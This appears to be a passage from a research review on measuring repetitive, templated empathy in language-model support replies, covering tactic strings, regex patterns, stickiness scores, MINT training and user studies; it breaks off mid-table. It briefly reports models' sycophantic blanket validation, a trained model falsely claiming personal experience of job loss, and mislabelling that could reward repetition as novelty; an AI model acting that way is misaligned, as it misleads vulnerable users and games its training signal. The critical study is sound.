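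A similarity score can exaggerate how alike two replies are when both answer the same prompt. Jiang and colleagues (2025) warned that language models were merging into an "Artificial Hivemind", partly because many pairs of replies to the same prompt scored above 0.8, while replies to unrelated prompts scored only about 0.11. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used a fairer baseline of replies to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. The median score for these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition was real, but much of the similarity came from answering the same prompt. Evaluators who put one remark in different contexts should be similarly cautious, because the replies all share the remark's subject.

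In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) looked for grammatical patterns by replacing each word with its part of speech and searching for recurring sequences. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only the word "a", but both run article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun. In a test on film reviews, 95% of the models' summaries contained at least one common part-of-speech sequence six words long, compared with 38% of human texts.

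Longer texts have more chances to contain a template, so Shaib and colleagues also measured templates per word. Most models still used more templates than people, but GPT-4o's rate was almost the same as the rate in human summaries (0.041 against 0.040). People also use templates often in formulaic genres such as medical evidence reviews, where 83% of human texts contained one, close to the models' 88%.

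A pattern can also span a whole text. *QUDsim* (Namuduri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats a text as a series of answers to unspoken questions. A language model divides the text into segments, strips out names and details, and writes one or two questions that each segment answers. It then searches another text for answers to the same questions. Two segments match only if each answers the other's questions well enough.

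In one example, Gemini wrote two stories in which the head of NASA has to tell the incoming president a secret, which is that the Earth is flat in one story and that it is the centre of the solar system in the other. Both stories describe a briefing, explain how and why officials deceived the public, and reflect on the burden of preventing social upheaval. The prompt didn't require this plot, and a person who answered the flat-Earth version wrote a recollection instead. In one comparison, cosine similarity paired the wrong passages. Both passages mentioned chaos and panic, but one gave them as the reason for the deception and the other as a consequence of ending it.

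QUDsim is only modestly better than the alternatives. Namuduri and colleagues scored its matches against those of human annotators on a scale from 0 to 1, penalising both missed and false matches. QUDsim scored 0.38, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.36 when simply asked to rate similarity of structure, and single-word overlap and cosine similarity scored 0.30 and 0.29. The task is also hard for people. When two annotators looked for the sentences that answered a question, their selections overlapped by only 45% on average.

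None of these measures captures a phrase's purpose, such as comforting the reader or telling them what to do. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) found that models repeated their supportive tactics from one message to the next far more than people did, but a standard measure of meaning similarity gave both groups nearly the same score, 0.86 and 0.87.

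### Turning a reply into a string of tactics

Gueorguieva and colleagues label these supportive functions directly. They began with tactics from psychological research, then revised the list while reading replies to Reddit posts. The examples below are invented replies to someone who has failed a driving test.

| Tactic | Letter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | X | "Oh no, I'm gutted for you." |
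| Validation | V | "It's normal to be upset." |
| Paraphrasing | P | "So you stalled twice and ran out of time." |
| Empowerment | E | "You've got this." |
| Reappraisal | R | "One bad morning doesn't make you a bad driver." |
| Advice | A | "Book another lesson this week." |
| Information | I | "Nerves can slow your reactions." |
| Questioning | Not in the pattern | "What happened?" |
| Assistance | Not in the pattern | "I could take you out to practise on Sunday." |
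| Self-disclosure | Not in the pattern | "I failed mine three times." |

The researchers dropped a few rare categories, including thanks, prayers and terms of endearment such as "honey". This removes little of the variety in human replies, since less than 3% of the text in either study fitted none of the ten tactics.

A rater labels each phrase with a single tactic, and one sentence can contain several tactics. For example, "It's understandable that you're feeling overwhelmed" splits into a validation ("it's understandable that") and a paraphrase ("you're feeling overwhelmed"). Consecutive phrases with the same label count once, so three suggestions in a row become a single A. The letters in order form a string, which is XPVEAI for both of the invented replies at the start of this section.

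Three raters tested the system on 100 replies. Their agreement on which tactics each sentence contained was 0.78 on a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance. They agreed less on exact strings. Turning one rater's string into another's took 3.7 changes on average, and the strings were about 10.6 letters long. Individual strings are therefore rather uncertain, and a useful pattern has to allow for small differences between them.

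### Pattern 1, symbol by symbol

To describe many similar strings at once, Gueorguieva and colleagues use regular expressions, a notation that programmers use to search text. Their shortest template, Pattern 1, is:

`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`

| Symbols | Meaning | Part of XPVEAI |
|---|---|---|
| `^` | Start at the beginning of the reply | |
| `X?` | One emotional expression, or none | X |
| `[PV]+` | One or more letters, each of them P or V | PV |
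| `[XE]?` | One X or one E, or neither | E |
| `[AIP]+` | One or more letters, each of them A, I or P | AI |

The square brackets list the letters allowed at that point, in any order. A question mark makes the item before it optional, and a plus sign allows it to repeat. Pattern 1 would also match VPA or PVPVAIA, but not a reply that opens with advice.

The pattern has to fit the beginning of a reply but doesn't have to reach the end. If the reply to the bereaved woman went on to ask "Who's with you?", Pattern 1 would still match the first six of its seven letters. The researchers therefore report two figures:

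coverage across replies = replies that match ÷ all replies

coverage within replies = letters matched ÷ letters in the reply, averaged over the replies that match

A short pattern fits many replies but accounts for little of each one, while a long pattern does the opposite. The researchers looked for a balance by reading replies and by running a program that extended candidate patterns one piece at a time. The result was a series of five patterns, of which Pattern 5 is the longest:

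`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+`

In Pattern 5, the reply opens by restating and validating, then alternates between practical help and emotional support. Some replies are too short to complete this sequence, so the Pattern 5 results also include replies that one of the four shorter patterns covers from beginning to end.

### How many replies match

The first study used 101 Reddit posts about relationships, family and friends, work or school, travel, and mental health. Twenty-seven people with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies, and three models wrote 101 each. Human raters labelled the tactics in the replies.

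The second study tested the same patterns on 1,000 other posts and newer models from the same three families. As a human comparison, the researchers took the top-voted comment of at least 100 words on each post. This was too much text to label by hand, so Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, labelled the tactics.

| Study | Writer | Replies matching Pattern 1 | Replies matching the full pattern | Share of each matching reply covered by the full pattern |
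|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | People with psychology training | 61.0% | 40.3% | 81.7% |
| First | GPT-4 Turbo | 88.1% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| First | Llama 3.1 | 92.1% | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| First | Qwen2.5 | 91.1% | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| Second | Reddit commenters | 11.7% | 6.4% | 90.3% |
| Second | GPT-4o | 71.9% | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| Second | Llama 3.3 | 87.9% | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| Second | Qwen3 | 61.9% | 59.9% | 81.1% |

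The full pattern matched 83–90% of the models' replies in the first study and 60–83% in the second. The second result is stronger evidence because the researchers had fixed the pattern before they applied it to these replies. The drop between the studies is hard to explain because the posts, the models and the labelling method all changed.

In the first study, the models used about as many different tactics per reply as people did, averaging between 5.1 and 5.5 compared with 5.5 for people. But the models kept choosing the same ones. Each model paraphrased, validated and gave advice in at least 89% of its replies. People paraphrased and advised about as often, but varied more in what they added. The models never disclosed an experience of their own and seldom asked questions, with question rates from 0.9% for Qwen2.5 to 10.9% for Llama 3.1.

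### What a match requires

After its opening, the full pattern doesn't restrict the order of the seven tactics. It alternates between `[VXER]+` and `[AIP]+`, which together contain all seven letters, so any string of those letters can be divided into alternating blocks. A reply that matches Pattern 1 and uses only the seven tactics will therefore pass the full test. A reply that matches Pattern 1 can fail only if a question, an offer of help or a self-disclosure appears before the full pattern is complete.

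The opening is also looser than it looks. Because `[AIP]+` accepts paraphrasing, a reply can match without giving practical help. For example, "It's understandable that you're feeling overwhelmed" is coded VP, and that one sentence satisfies all of Pattern 1. In the second study, Llama 3.3 gave advice in 54.6% of its replies and information in 19.6%, so at most 74.2% contained either. But 82.9% matched the full pattern, so at least 8.7% of its replies matched without advice or information.

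The match rate mainly reflects how a reply opens and whether it avoids questions, offers of help and self-disclosure. In the first study, 61.0% of human replies had the right opening, but only 40.3% matched the full pattern, so a third of those with the right opening must have failed because they used one of these tactics. Only 1–8% of the model replies with the right opening failed this way.

Part of this difference is expected. A language model has no childhood to talk about and can't offer to drive someone to hospital. Reddit commenters often reply because they have been through something similar, and 68.2% of them disclosed a personal experience. The pattern leaves out self-disclosure, so it excludes most of these comments unless the disclosure comes late enough.

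Self-disclosure probably explains only part of the gap. The other 31.8% of commenters disclosed nothing, and even if every match came from this group, only 20% of its comments would match (6.4 ÷ 31.8). The models' rates were at least three times as high. Some of these commenters will have asked questions or offered help, but many must have opened differently. The models do seem more uniform than the commenters, although comparing 6% with 60–83% exaggerates the difference.

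Labelling errors affect these figures less than one might expect. When the researchers tested Claude on the human-labelled replies, it averaged 0.70 out of 1, scoring 0.84 for advice, 0.59 for validation and 0.45 for reappraisal. Confusing validation with reappraisal after the opening doesn't change whether a reply matches, because the pattern accepts both at the same points. Errors in the first few letters matter more because they can create or remove a match.

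### One model compared with many people

Some of the uniformity in the models' replies may come from their prompt, which had them act as a peer supporter and write 100 to 150 words. The people in the first study had to write as a close friend, at any length, and the Reddit commenters had no instructions. The models often exceeded the limit, but their replies were still similar in length, and replies of similar length have room for similar moves. In the second study, GPT-4o's replies averaged 179 words with a standard deviation of 8, while the commenters' replies averaged 183 with a standard deviation of 99.

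The human match rate also depends heavily on which people the researchers choose. It was 40% for paid writers with psychology training and 6% for volunteers on Reddit. Training may have taught the paid writers to open by restating and validating, and Gueorguieva and colleagues could not rule out that some of them used AI. Match rates need a fair baseline, just as Schaeffer and colleagues argue similarity scores do, but neither group shows what people would write if given the models' instructions.

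The researchers developed the pattern to describe model replies, which also favours a high match rate for the models. If they had looked for the most common pattern in the Reddit comments, they might have found one that includes self-disclosure and fits far more of those comments than this one did.

The studies also compare each model with a group of people, which makes the results harder to interpret. The 27 writers in the first study could vary a great deal as a group even if each had a fixed habit. One might always begin with a question and another with a story about their own life. A habit would count as templated only if it fit the models' pattern. Each person wrote about 11 replies on average, enough for a rough check of how often individuals repeat themselves.

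The right comparison depends on the question. If millions of people get support from the same model, it makes sense to compare its replies with those of a crowd, since the model may be replacing many different friends. But to judge whether a model adapts less than a person does, researchers should compare its replies to different people with one person's replies to different people, because a model could be more uniform than a crowd and still vary its replies more than most people in the crowd do.

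### Why readers like the replies

In the first study, 500 participants each rated a few replies without knowing who had written them. On a five-point scale for empathy, the models' replies averaged 4.14 to 4.20 and the human replies 3.71. Length can't explain the difference, because Llama 3.1's replies averaged 147 words and the human ones 234.

The opening moves may be part of the reason. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants, in which readers preferred AI replies even to those of trained crisis responders. Readers felt that the AI replies conveyed more understanding, validation and care, which partly explained the higher ratings. Paraphrasing can convey understanding and an emotional expression can convey care, so a reply that opens with XPV can convey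 all three from the start.

Models also tend to offer more help in each reply. *Empathy on Demand* (2026) compared model and human messages of support for people who had experienced verbal harassment. The models suggested an average of 5.6 coping strategies per message, while human supporters suggested 1.3. The quality of the models' empathic language was also more consistent. A template could help here by ensuring that every reply acknowledges the person's feelings, which human writers sometimes forget to do.

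Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that models succeed because they have learned a well-liked template. This is plausible, but the ratings don't test it directly, because they compare models with people, and the models' replies may have other qualities that readers like, such as clearer prose or more careful attention to the post. Comparing the human replies with each other would be a better test. About 117 of the 290 matched the full pattern, and if readers preferred those to the rest, the pattern would be a more likely cause.

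The ratings also come from people who each read only four to eight replies, written by a mix of humans and AI in response to different posts. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect people to notice the pattern after repeated use, when a reply that once seemed thoughtful may start to seem clichéd. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* found that people can prefer a human source even when they rate the AI's empathy higher, so high ratings don't settle what people want.

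### A template or a skill?

Gueorguieva and colleagues note that the replies are coherent and often refer back to what the person wrote, unlike an automated voicemail message. But they argue that a model that uses the same pattern in every kind of situation must be ignoring some features of those situations. They connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. A model that validates users in every situation will comfort someone who is grieving, but it may also reassure someone who has just treated a friend badly.

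The argument depends on whether the situations called for different tactics. The posts in both studies came from people seeking support, and most of them probably wanted a reply that recognised their feelings. If it is nearly always best to begin by restating and validating, a skilled supporter would do so. They would adapt what they restate, which feeling they validate and what advice they give, but the tactic letters record none of this.

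Kumar and colleagues describe empathic communication as an idiom, a set of conventional moves that people can learn and use to express concern they already feel. Health professionals and therapists train in these techniques, and people don't generally conclude from this that their concern is fake.

Some of their evidence supports the idea that skill makes people more alike. They measured each message's novelty as 1 minus its similarity to the closest message from another participant in the same scenario. Randomly chosen human conversations averaged 0.44, while the 10% with the highest empathy scores averaged 0.35 to 0.38. But four models playing the supporter, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, averaged only 0.18 to 0.20. Skill can therefore explain some of the models' sameness, but probably not all of it. Three of the four models are newer than those that wrote replies for the tactic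 studies.

Kumar and colleagues also searched their participants' conversations for the five patterns from Gueorguieva and colleagues. Pattern 1 appeared in 12.5% of conversations, and each of the others appeared in fewer than 5%. After coaching from a language model, participants scored better on empathy, but Pattern 1 became no more common, with frequencies of 13.0%, 13.9% and 12.6% over three conversations.

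This shows that people can improve without adopting the models' template, but the coach was also steering them away from it. It encouraged open questions, which the template excludes, and discouraged unsolicited advice, which the template allows and the models in the first study gave almost every time. By the coach's standards, the models' usual reply contains too much advice and too few questions, even if readers like it.

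A skilled supporter also knows when to abandon the usual moves. Someone who writes "I read my daughter's diary and I'd do it again" may need a question before any validation, and someone whose flight leaves in an hour may need the gate number before any sympathy. A model's usual pattern would look more like a skill than a habit if the model changed it in cases like these, instead of opening both replies by saying that the person's feelings were understandable.

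## Repetition over a conversation, and training models to vary

A model can also repeat itself within a single conversation. Zhan and colleagues illustrate this with a user who feels overwhelmed at work. The user first says that a manager keeps adding projects, then admits being afraid of looking incompetent, and finally can't work out where to start because everything feels urgent. An ordinary model paraphrases and validates each time. Its third reply includes "it makes sense you'd feel stuck", when a suggestion about where to start would be more useful.

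To measure this kind of repetition, Zhan and colleagues label each reply with the ten tactics from Gueorguieva and colleagues. They then calculate tactic stickiness, the probability that a tactic used in one turn appears again in the next:

stickiness = tactics from the previous turn that appear again ÷ tactics in the previous turn

Suppose one reply validates, paraphrases and advises, and the next validates, paraphrases and asks a question. Two of the first reply's three tactics reappear in the second, so stickiness is 0.67 for this pair of turns.

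Language models acting as supporters averaged 0.50 to 0.56, while people averaged 0.27. This difference barely showed up in the measure of meaning similarity. The two models that Zhan and colleagues set out to improve, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, date from 2025 and are far smaller than the models behind popular chatbots, so current systems may behave differently.

### Longer replies repeat more tactics

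People in the test conversations wrote about 21 words per turn and used 1.97 tactics on average. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 70 words and used 4.49. A reply with more tactics is more likely to include one from the previous turn, even if the writer chooses them at random. If all ten tactics are equally common and each turn is independent of the last, the expected score is easy to work out:

chance stickiness = average number of tactics per turn ÷ 10

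This gives chance scores of 0.20 for people and 0.45 for Qwen3-1.7B. Their actual scores were 0.27 and 0.51, so people exceeded chance by 0.07 and the model by 0.06. Qwen3-4B exceeded chance by 0.10, scoring 0.57 against 0.47. Most of the gap between models and people therefore comes from the length of the replies.

Using some tactics more often than others also raises the score. A model that used each of five tactics in 60% of its replies and each of the other five in 30% would average 4.5 tactics per reply, but its expected stickiness would be 0.50, compared with 0.45 if it used all ten equally often. The score rises because the model uses the same tactics often throughout, not because it copies its last reply. The models in Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study showed this pattern when they paraphrased, validated and gave advice in nearly every reply.

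A better test compares how often a tactic appears after turns that used it with how often it appears after turns that didn't. Long replies raise both rates, so the gap between them is a clearer sign of repetition than the first rate (stickiness) alone. Still, a user who gets validation, a paraphrase and advice in every reply experiences repetition whatever its cause, and shorter replies might be the simplest way to reduce it.

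There is some evidence that users dislike repeated tactics. Zhan and colleagues examined 69 conversations after which users rated the AI. Users were less willing to use the AI again when its stickiness was higher (correlation −0.29). But this was the only statistically significant result among eight tests, and the users may have disliked long replies more than repeated tactics.

### Rewarding a change of tactics

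Zhan and colleagues then trained the two Qwen models to change tactics from one turn to the next. Their method, MINT, uses GRPO, which Yang and colleagues also used to train Kimi-Audio to respond to tone. In both cases, a program scores eight candidate replies at a time, but MINT's score combines quality and novelty.

The quality score comes from PsychoCounsel, a program trained on more than 36,000 pairs of counselling replies to predict which of two replies is better. For the novelty score, ten classifiers, one for each tactic, check each sentence. They averaged 0.80 out of 1 against a trained annotator's labels, ranging from 0.94 for questioning to 0.59 for reappraisal. This average is slightly below the 0.86 in *HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support conversations in which a language model labels 15 strategies.

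The program works out each tactic's share of the labels in the new reply and in the previous supporter turn. It then measures how far the new shares depart from the old ones, using a standard formula called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

novelty = sum over tactics of (new share × ln(new share ÷ old share))

The formula divides by each tactic's old share, which would be zero for a tactic absent from the previous turn, so the program adds 0.1 to every tactic's count. Suppose the previous turn contained two validations and two pieces of advice, and the new reply contains two questions and two paraphrases. After the additions, each turn's counts sum to 5. A tactic used twice has a share of 2.1 ÷ 5 = 0.42, and an unused one has a share of 0.1 ÷ 5 = 0.02.

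| Tactic | Old share | New share | Contribution to novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 0.42 | 0.02 | −0.06 |
| Advice | 0.42 | 0.02 | −0.06 |
| Questioning | 0.02 | 0.42 | 1.28 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.02 | 0.42 | 1.28 |
| Each of the other six | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Total | | | 2.44 |

Repeating the same tactics in the same proportions would score 0. Keeping the validations and replacing only the advice with questions would score 1.22.

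The program rescales quality and novelty within each group of eight candidates, so that the best candidate on each measure gets 1 and the worst gets 0. It then adds the two scores. A reply with 0.7 for quality and 0.9 for novelty therefore scores higher than one with 1.0 and 0.2. Replies longer than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) lose part of their score.

The novelty score depends only on the two replies, not on what the user said. If a user responds to a suggestion with "That helped, what else could I try?", the obvious reply is more advice, but it would lose points for novelty. The quality score takes the conversation into account and may make up for this. The novelty score rewards variation but gives no extra credit for asking a question because the user was vague, or giving a fact because the user was misinformed, so any pressure to adapt has to come from the quality score.

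The novelty score also compares each reply only with the previous one. A model could score 2.44 every time by alternating between replies that validate and advise and replies that question and paraphrase, but a user would soon recognise that pattern too.

### What the training changed

The test used 315 supporter turns from 50 Lend an Ear conversations. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, rated each reply from 1 to 5 on the platform's six criteria. The empathy score in the table is the average of these ratings, with those for undesirable behaviour reversed. The chance column shows the result of the calculation above for each row.

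| Writer | Words | Tactics per reply | Stickiness by chance | Actual stickiness | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21 | 1.97 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 2.90 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, no extra training | 70 | 4.49 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 3.60 |
| Prompt listing earlier tactics | 66 | 3.63 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 3.89 |
| Trained for quality | 199 | 6.43 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 4.42 |
| Trained for quality and novelty | 171 | 5.04 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 4.54 |
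| Trained for quality and breadth | 241 | 8.57 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 3.56 |
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 75 | 4.65 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 3.75 |
| Prompt listing earlier tactics | 73 | 4.54 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 3.78 |
| Trained for quality | 205 | 6.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 4.62 |
| Trained for quality and novelty | 170 | 4.67 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 4.67 |
| Trained for quality and breadth | 197 | 8.83 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 3.49 |

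Actual stickiness stays close to the chance figure in most rows. Training for quality alone raised it from 0.51 to 0.65 in the smaller model, but the replies also became almost three times as long.

Novelty training cut the larger model's stickiness by 26%, from 0.57 to 0.42. The number of tactics hardly changed, so length can't explain the drop. The smaller model's stickiness stayed at 0.51. Without any training, a prompt that listed the tactics used so far and asked for different ones lowered the larger model's stickiness to 0.40, but it barely improved empathy.

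Zhan and colleagues report that MINT raised empathy by an average of 25.3% over the untrained models. Training for quality alone raised it by about 23%, so rewarding novelty added little. Its clearest benefit was less unsolicited advice. The larger model's rating for this fault fell from 2.01 to 1.73 with quality training alone, and to 1.11 with both rewards.

Another variant rewarded breadth, a wide mix of tactics within a single reply. The models used almost nine of the ten tactics every time, and their empathy scores fell below those of the untrained models. A reply with that many tactics has to offer personal help or describe the writer's own experiences. The rating for shifting the focus to oneself rose from about 1.1 to 3.6 in the smaller model and 4.2 in the larger one, and unsolicited advice also increased.

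The researchers also tried rewarding less predictable word choice instead of new tactics. This left the larger model's stickiness at 0.57 and raised the smaller model's to 0.63, which is further evidence that a model can vary its words without varying its tactics.

The human supporters in the table have the lowest empathy score, partly because they wrote so little. In one conversation, the user describes feeling detached from everything and going through the motions, and the supporter replies, "The fake it till you make it approach?" The supporters were ordinary participants practising on a language model that played the person in trouble, so the comparison doesn't show that the trained models would do better than a counsellor.

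### Repetition the test could miss

The models in this test wrote each reply after a history in which a person had written all the earlier supporter turns. Zhan and colleagues did this because the user's next message responds to what that person said and would make no sense after a different reply. In their printed examples, they also measure repetition by comparing the model's reply with the person's last supporter turn. A low score there shows that a model doesn't repeat the tactics someone else has just used, which is easier than not repeating its own.

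A sample transcript on the MINT project page shows the kind of repetition this can hide. The trained model answers three messages about feeling detached, and all three replies begin "Your words feel heavy". A user who received all three would notice the repetition at once, but the model couldn't detect it because its earlier replies weren't in its input.

In another transcript, about losing a job, the trained model tells the user "I've been there too" in all three replies, and adds in the first that it suffered a similar loss a few years ago. This is false, since a language model has never lost a job. The classifiers label the claim as self-disclosure in the first two replies but as paraphrasing and validation in the third. This kind of mislabeling can make a repeated phrase look like a new tactic, and during training it could earn the model a reward for novelty.

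### Tactics that shift with the user's distress

A test of whether a model adapts its tactics to the user has to measure something about the user as well as the reply. Star, Aquilina and Lin did this in *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026), using 472 Reddit posts from people seeking support. They split each post into fragments of about 23 words and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, so the details of the situation came out gradually. Another model labelled each of the 3,170 replies with up to three kinds of support from a list of twelve.

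The researchers trained classifiers on the model's internal activity to estimate the user's distress at each turn, much as Bollepally and colleagues did for emotions. The classifiers sorted each turn into no distress, mild distress, or moderate or higher distress. Teaching, which covers facts, skills and explanations, appeared in 35.8% of replies at the lowest level and 8.3% at the highest. Validation rose from 28.4% to 59.4%, while advice didn't change significantly.

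A second model, OLMo-3-7B, also showed the fall in teaching but not the rise in validation. It validated in roughly 60–67% of its replies at every level of distress. The validation labels are also unreliable. Two human annotators barely agreed on them (kappa 0.16), and the labelling model applied them more often than either person did.

These results suggest that even a small model changes some of its tactics with the user's state, but the cause is less certain. A fragment that asks a factual question probably shows little distress and also calls for an explanation, so the model may be responding to the question rather than the feeling. The estimate of the user's state is inferred from the model's internal activity and may be wrong. Few turns were placed at the lowest level, which Star and colleagues warn can exaggerate the differences there.

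Changing a reply in response to distress doesn't always improve it. In one conversation, a 16-year-old whose girlfriend is pregnant asks what to do, what to buy and where to find parenting courses. The model's fourth reply gives some tips and ends, "you're going to be an amazing dad!" Star and colleagues worry that praise is crowding out the practical help the user requested. The example supports this only partly, because the fourth reply still contains advice. But an upset person can need information as well as comfort, so a model that always gave less information as distress rose would serve such a person badly.

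### When users notice the same validation every time

*MATE* (Hong, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked participants whether their conversations felt repetitive, which labels and classifiers can't measure. Its two studies had 29 and 53 participants, all young Korean adults. Each participant chatted in Korean with GPT-4o, and both sides answered 33 questions from a procedure that psychologists use to bring strangers closer together. The questions begin with light topics, such as whom one would invite to dinner, and move on to more personal ones, such as one's most terrible memory or a personal problem.

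The researchers gave GPT-4o one of three personas based on a questionnaire about personality, values and interests. The matched persona had the participant's own answers. The mismatched persona had the opposite ones, so a 7 out of 7 became a 1. The neutral persona had a middling score on every item. Participants rated how close they felt to their partner after each of three stages and gave an interview at the end.

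In the first study, GPT-4o replied without special instructions about style. One participant told a life story that included a hard time in high school, depression during the pandemic, a difficult break from university, and a happier return to student clubs. GPT-4o replied that the participant had been through a lot, said it was glad about the clubs, and asked whether to move on to the next question. The reply mentions a detail from the story, but most of it would suit almost any life story.

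Other participants described the same problem. One was disappointed that the partner "only validated my responses". Another complained that it picked out keywords and returned "generic, surface-level empathy statements". Hong and colleagues note that each reply contained some acknowledgement, validation or reflection, and that participants noticed the failure only when the same validation followed whatever they shared.

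Participants nevertheless felt closer to GPT-4o as the conversation went on. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the act of sharing personal things, which tends to create closeness even when the replies are hollow. An evaluator who measured only closeness would therefore miss the complaints.

### A more natural voice, and too much agreement

In the second study, GPT-4o checked and revised each reply before the participant saw it. The revision prompt had four rules:

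- leave out the subject of a sentence or address the partner as "you"
- end sentences with a line break instead of a full stop
- don't ask for the partner's opinion
- offer advice or empathy only when the partner's concern fits the persona

The first two rules were meant to make the replies sound like casual messages, and the last to make the empathy more selective. Formal sentence endings almost disappeared from the replies, and informal markers such as emoticons became more than four times as common. Participants said the partner seemed like a real person, and after the first stage they felt 27% closer to it than participants in the first study had.

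That advantage was no longer statistically significant by the third stage, and some participants now complained that the partner was too positive. One described it as "almost too inhumanly positive", and another found its constant encouragement insincere. Among participants with a matched persona, 10 of 16 (62.5%) complained of excessive agreement or positivity, compared with 1 of 13 (7.7%) in the first study. The groups are small and contain different people, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

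Hong and colleagues suggest that the fourth rule backfired. A matched persona shares the participant's outlook, so most concerns fit the persona and the rule nearly always permits empathy. In line with this, words of agreement such as "I agree" and "me too" increased by 98% with matched personas and by 25% with mismatched ones.

The percentages make the explanation look stronger than it is. Agreement rose to 0.20 in both groups, from 0.10 with matched personas and 0.16 with mismatched ones. Since both groups ended at the same level, the number of agreeing phrases can't explain why the complaints were concentrated among people with matched personas. Perhaps agreement sounds less sincere from someone who already shares all one's opinions.

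The ban on asking for the partner's opinion may also have contributed. A supporter who can't ask a question has fewer ways to respond to a painful disclosure, and encouragement is one of the easiest that remain. Hong and colleagues changed all four rules at once and don't attribute the result to any one of them. Testing each rule separately would help show which ones contributed.

Agreement was also hard to measure. The researchers counted keywords, and when two people labelled a sample of 200 replies by hand, their labels matched only moderately (kappa = 0.40). After they resolved their differences, their labels included 51 cases of agreement that the keywords had missed. But the hand labels also showed an increase, from 44% of the sampled replies in the first study to 70% in the second, so the increase is probably real, even if its size is uncertain.

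Finally, Hong and colleagues tested whether an established automatic measure of empathy could identify the conversations in which participants had criticized the empathy. They applied it to 29 conversations from the second study. Participants had described the empathy as hollow, overly positive or unconditional in 20 of them, and as well judged in the other nine. The median empathy score was 0.303 for the first group and 0.313 for the second, and none of the measure's four scores differed significantly between the groups.

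One group had only nine conversations, so the comparison could have detected only a large difference, and the measure may have worked less well on English translations of Korean messages. The measure also scores each reply separately, so a warm, encouraging reply can get the same score the tenth time it appears as the first, even if the user has stopped believing it by then.

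## Checking that a change in the reply follows from the cue

Replies to different users may differ because of random word choice, copied details or a change in the input that shouldn't matter. Evaluators can check for each of these.

The invented replies below all answer the remark "I've sold the piano". The first user's mother, who played the piano every evening, has just died. The second user is expecting a baby and needs room for a cot. The third is two months behind on the rent.

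| Model | Mother died | Baby due | Behind on rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "That's a big step. How do you feel?" | "Wow, a big decision! How are you feeling about it?" | "That can't have been easy. How does it feel?" |
| Template | "That's a big decision after your mother's death. Be kind to yourself." | "That's a big decision with a baby on the way. Be kind to yourself." | "That's a big decision with the rent overdue. Be kind to yourself." |
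| Adapting | "It'll be very quiet without her. Did you keep any of the sheet music?" | "One less thing to do in time! Will the cot fit where it stood?" | "Pay what you can now, and get any plan for the rest in writing." |

### Ruling out chance

The rewording model ignores the context, but its replies still differ. To find out how much difference to expect from chance, the evaluator runs each input several times and measures the distance between replies, for example as 1 minus their cosine similarity:

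excess distance = average distance between replies to different inputs − average distance between replies to the same input

Here are some invented averages for the first two users.

| Model | Among replies to "mother died" | Among replies to "baby due" | Between the two inputs | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.00 |
| Template | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 |
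| Adapting | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.50 − 0.24 = 0.26 |

An evaluator who collected one reply per input could measure only the distances between replies to different inputs, and would probably conclude that the rewording model responds to context more than the template model does.

A small excess can also arise by luck. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, handle this by pooling the replies to both inputs, dividing them at random into two equal groups and recalculating the score many times:

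p = (1 + number of random divisions that score at least as high as the real one) ÷ (1 + number of random divisions)

If 9 of 999 random divisions score as high as the real one, p is 10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.01, counting the real division. Rauba and colleagues shuffle the replies rather than the distances because one odd reply affects several distances at once. Their own score compares the whole spread of similarities instead of the averages, so it can also detect a change in how varied the replies are.

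The check needs at least four replies per input. With three replies to each of two inputs, the six replies can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so a perfect separation could happen by chance one time in ten. With four replies per input, there are 35 ways, and the probability falls to about 0.03. For AEQ-Bench, four replies to each of the 1,885 items would require 7,540 replies per model.

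The template model passes this check because its replies mention a death in one case and a baby in the other, and these inserted details alone can produce a reliable excess.

### Matching replies to users

The matching task that Miller and colleagues used to audit judges can also test a model. The judge receives a group of inputs and the model's replies in shuffled order, then pairs each input with a reply.

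The probability of getting every pair right by luck falls quickly as the group grows:

| Inputs in the group | All correct by luck |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | 1 in 6 |
| 4 | 1 in 24 |

AEQ-Bench has groups of all three sizes. A judge guessing at random would correctly match about 152 of the 303 GigaSpeech groups, 47 of the 281 MELD groups and 5 of the 109 tone groups, so an evaluator should compare the score on each collection with the chance level for that collection.

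The rewording model's replies could go to any of the three users, so a judge should match all three correctly about one time in six. The judge matches the template model's replies perfectly, because each one repeats the detail that identifies its user. The evaluator can show that the matches depend on this repetition by masking every word or phrase that restates part of the input.

| Model | Mother died | Baby due | Behind on rent |
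|---|---|---|---|
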